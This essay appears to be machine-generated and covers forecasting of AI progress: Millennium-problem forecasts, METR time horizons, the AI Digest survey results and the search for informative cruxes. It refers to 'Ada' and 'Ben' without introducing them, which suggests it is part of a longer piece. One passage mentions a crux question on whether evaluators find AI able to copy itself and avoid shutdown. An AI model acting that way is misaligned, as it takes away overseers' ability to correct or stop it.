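In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize problems and offered $1 million for each. By the start of 2026, mathematicians had solved only one. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine reports that the work relied heavily on a strategy that two mathematicians in Madrid had developed.

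On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets computers check each step. Two groups of Lean experts confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026).

Most forecasters had expected AI to take longer:

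| Forecasters | Question about Millennium problems | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2025 | AI solves one or substantially helps, by 2030 | 20.4% |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2025 | The same | 20.5% |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | The same, by 2040 | 60% |
| Metaculus users, late 2025 | AI solves the next one | 38% |
| Metaculus users, mid-2026 | Date when an AI working independently solves one | December 2035 |
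| Superforecasters, 2026 | Anyone solves another by the end of 2026 | 10% |

The panel's figures for 2030 come from Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, and the 60% comes from Murphy and colleagues. Metaculus user isinlor (2020) wrote the question about the next problem. The date comes from Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which had only 17 forecasters. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports the 10% forecast and that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

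Several of these forecasts could still prove right because of how the questions define a solution. The LEAP question requires the Clay Institute to recognize the solution, which it can't do until at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the interview, noticed this rule and gave 2% for 2027. He will almost certainly be right about that deadline, although AI has already solved two of the problems. He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median.

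The institute may take longer than two years. It awarded the prize for the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem solved before 2026, seven years after the proof was published. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute has not decided whether to award the prize for the Riemann hypothesis, and that its president told the BBC the prize rules come from "a pre-AI era". Alpöge directed the project, so this proof probably won't count as the work of an AI "operating independently".

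A group that wants to learn whom to trust should separate forecasts about mathematics from forecasts about what prize committees will do. Among LEAP's experts, a quarter gave more than 81% for 2040 and another quarter gave less than 30%. If two experts gave exactly 81% and 30%, a positive result would move their weights from 50% each to 73% and 27%. But if the expert who said 30% mainly doubted that the institute would credit an AI, the proof alone is no reason to trust that expert's AI forecasts less.

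The proof might move a forecast for AGI in either direction described above. *Understanding AI* suggests that AI may be close to superintelligence, or that its ability to prove such theorems may not extend far beyond fields like mathematics and coding. On the first view, the proof is evidence about a common pace. On the second, it favors people like Ada, if X is mathematics and Y is work that's harder to check.

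### Long tasks and judgment

METR's time horizons have also risen faster than forecasters expected. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked respondents to predict the longest 80% time horizon any AI would reach by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. METR's trend implies roughly two more doublings by the end of December, which would put the figure near 12 hours.

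All three groups' forecasts were too low by similar amounts, so this result gives them all a reason to expect long coding tasks sooner but gives little reason to shift weight between groups.

*Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) is an update of this kind by a METR researcher, who published forecasts for 2026 on January 14 and concluded the next month that those for software engineering were already much too conservative.

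METR's original tasks became too easy for the best models, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published new measurements on November 20, using longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal doesn't give the success rate, so the working week can't be compared directly with the panel's 80% forecasts.

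The same models did much worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also found in November 2026 that leading models fell short of its standards on tasks from its own work.

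Figures from inside AI companies also show a large gap. Naam calculates that the 80% time horizon on real research tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible tasks, and about nine minutes at Google.

OpenAI's success rates also differ widely by type of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. Between March and October 2026, the overall rate doubled from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and rose from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These figures suggest that progress has a common pace across tasks, but also that differences between tasks persist.

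METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed is less informative about judgment. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR measured well-defined tasks and warned that its index, which covers work that is easy to check, might exaggerate the real improvement.

These results favor forecasters who expected checkable work early and judgment late, mostly because of the tasks AI has already achieved. AI's lack of judgment is weak evidence so far, because few people expected AI to have it by now. If one forecaster gave AI a 5% chance of having it by the end of 2026 and another gave 20%, its absence at that date would move their weights only from 50% each to 54% and 46%.

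### The AI Digest survey

A survey about 2025 allows a more systematic comparison of forecasts with outcomes. AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, collected forecasts from 421 people around the start of that year. Epoch AI analyzed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project:

| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
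| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top US problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

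The forecasts for mathematics and machine learning were almost exactly right, although OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24% by the time some people answered. The median forecast was too low for cybersecurity and revenue, and too high for software problems and public concern.

Forecasters also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. They gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium for cybersecurity and a 65% chance of the same rise for AI acting autonomously, and both happened.

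The errors went in both directions, so a wrong belief about the overall pace of AI can't explain them all. Some of the forecasters' written reasons applied to only one task. On Cybench, for example, many expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might make their models look dangerous.

About half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, by 2030. They tended to predict higher test scores than those who expected it later. The later group was slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. On this evidence, forecasters who initially trusted both groups equally should still give them about equal weight.

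This is only indirect evidence about Ada and Ben, because Epoch AI compared people with different overall dates, while Ada and Ben agree on the date and disagree about the tasks. A group's average score also doesn't show whether its members were right about the same things. To test the reweighting directly, researchers could find respondents who gave the same date for machine intelligence but disagreed about, say, cybersecurity and mathematics. They could then check whether being right about one predicted being right about the other.

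The test scores also may not measure what separates the two groups. Epoch AI notes that someone can expect high scores and still expect machine intelligence late, because they think the tests leave out much of what matters. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a cofounder of Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. If both predict the same scores, the results can't show which of them is right about what the tests leave out. Epoch AI also notes that performance on the five tests is quite correlated, so a group shouldn't reweight its members five times as if each result were separate evidence.

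The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with subject experts, with a similar result. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions about AI and other risks from the 2022 tournament that had answers by mid-2025.

### Choosing informative tasks in advance

If most results don't show whom to trust, a group should look for results that might. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 22 people, 11 skeptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it. At the start, the median skeptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. After eight weeks, the figures were 0.12%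 and 20%.

Participants looked for cruxes, questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their forecasts for 2100. To measure a question's value, the institute asked each person how likely a "yes" was and what they would believe after each answer. It gives these figures as an illustration:

| | Concerned | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 20% | 20% |
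| Catastrophe, if yes | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Catastrophe, if no | 29.7% | 0.41% |

Each person's conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability of each answer, average to their current forecast. For the concerned participant, 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. A question is more valuable if its answers would move a person's forecast further from that average.

The most valuable possible question would be whether the catastrophe will happen, answered by an oracle. The question in the table would remove about 5% of the concerned person's uncertainty and 9% of the skeptic's, with uncertainty measured by entropy. At least half the participants in each group had a question that was roughly this informative or more so.

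The institute also measured how much answering a question would bring two people's forecasts together. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow a typical pair's gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Economic effects and many measures of AI capability, which people often discuss, weren't strong cruxes.

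Ada and Ben would need a measure of something other than convergence. They already agree on 18%, so no question can bring their overall forecasts closer together, and success at X would move them apart, to 20% and 90%. A measure that rewards convergence would therefore rank X among the worst questions to ask, even though its answer would be strong evidence about whom to trust.

When forecasters agree on the date, the group should look for tasks on which their probabilities differ most. X is a good choice because either result changes the weights substantially. Success by the end of 2030 raises Ada's weight to 82%, and failure lowers it to 11%. If Ada had given X a 55% chance and Ben had given it 50%, success would raise her weight only to 52%.

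The participants also agreed about when powerful AI would arrive but disagreed about what would follow. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would be better than humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But when the institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answer was 2450 among skeptics and 2045 among concerned participants. Evidence about how long that displacement takes once powerful AI exists would therefore do far more to show which group is right than the arrival of powerful AI itself.

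AI models aren't yet reliable at choosing these questions. Reber and colleagues' models were poor at predicting the cruxes of their own forecasts. The researchers also cite CruxBench, a 2026 benchmark that scores a crux by how far its answer moves a prediction market. The strongest model scored 0.016 bits, against 0.007 for a baseline that chose the question's resolution date at random.

Measuring a question's value also requires conditional forecasts, such as the chance of Y if X succeeds. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions. They did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and experts there thought they were still behind top superforecasters on these.

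The number of forecasts a group needs to compare depends on the question. For basketball games, Reber and colleagues found a median of four distinct cruxes when comparing two forecasts and 28 when comparing nine, and the number showed no sign of leveling off. For questions on Metaculus, the number of cruxes leveled off at about five. Once a group knows which tasks its members disagree on, it should record each member's probabilities for those tasks before the results arrive.
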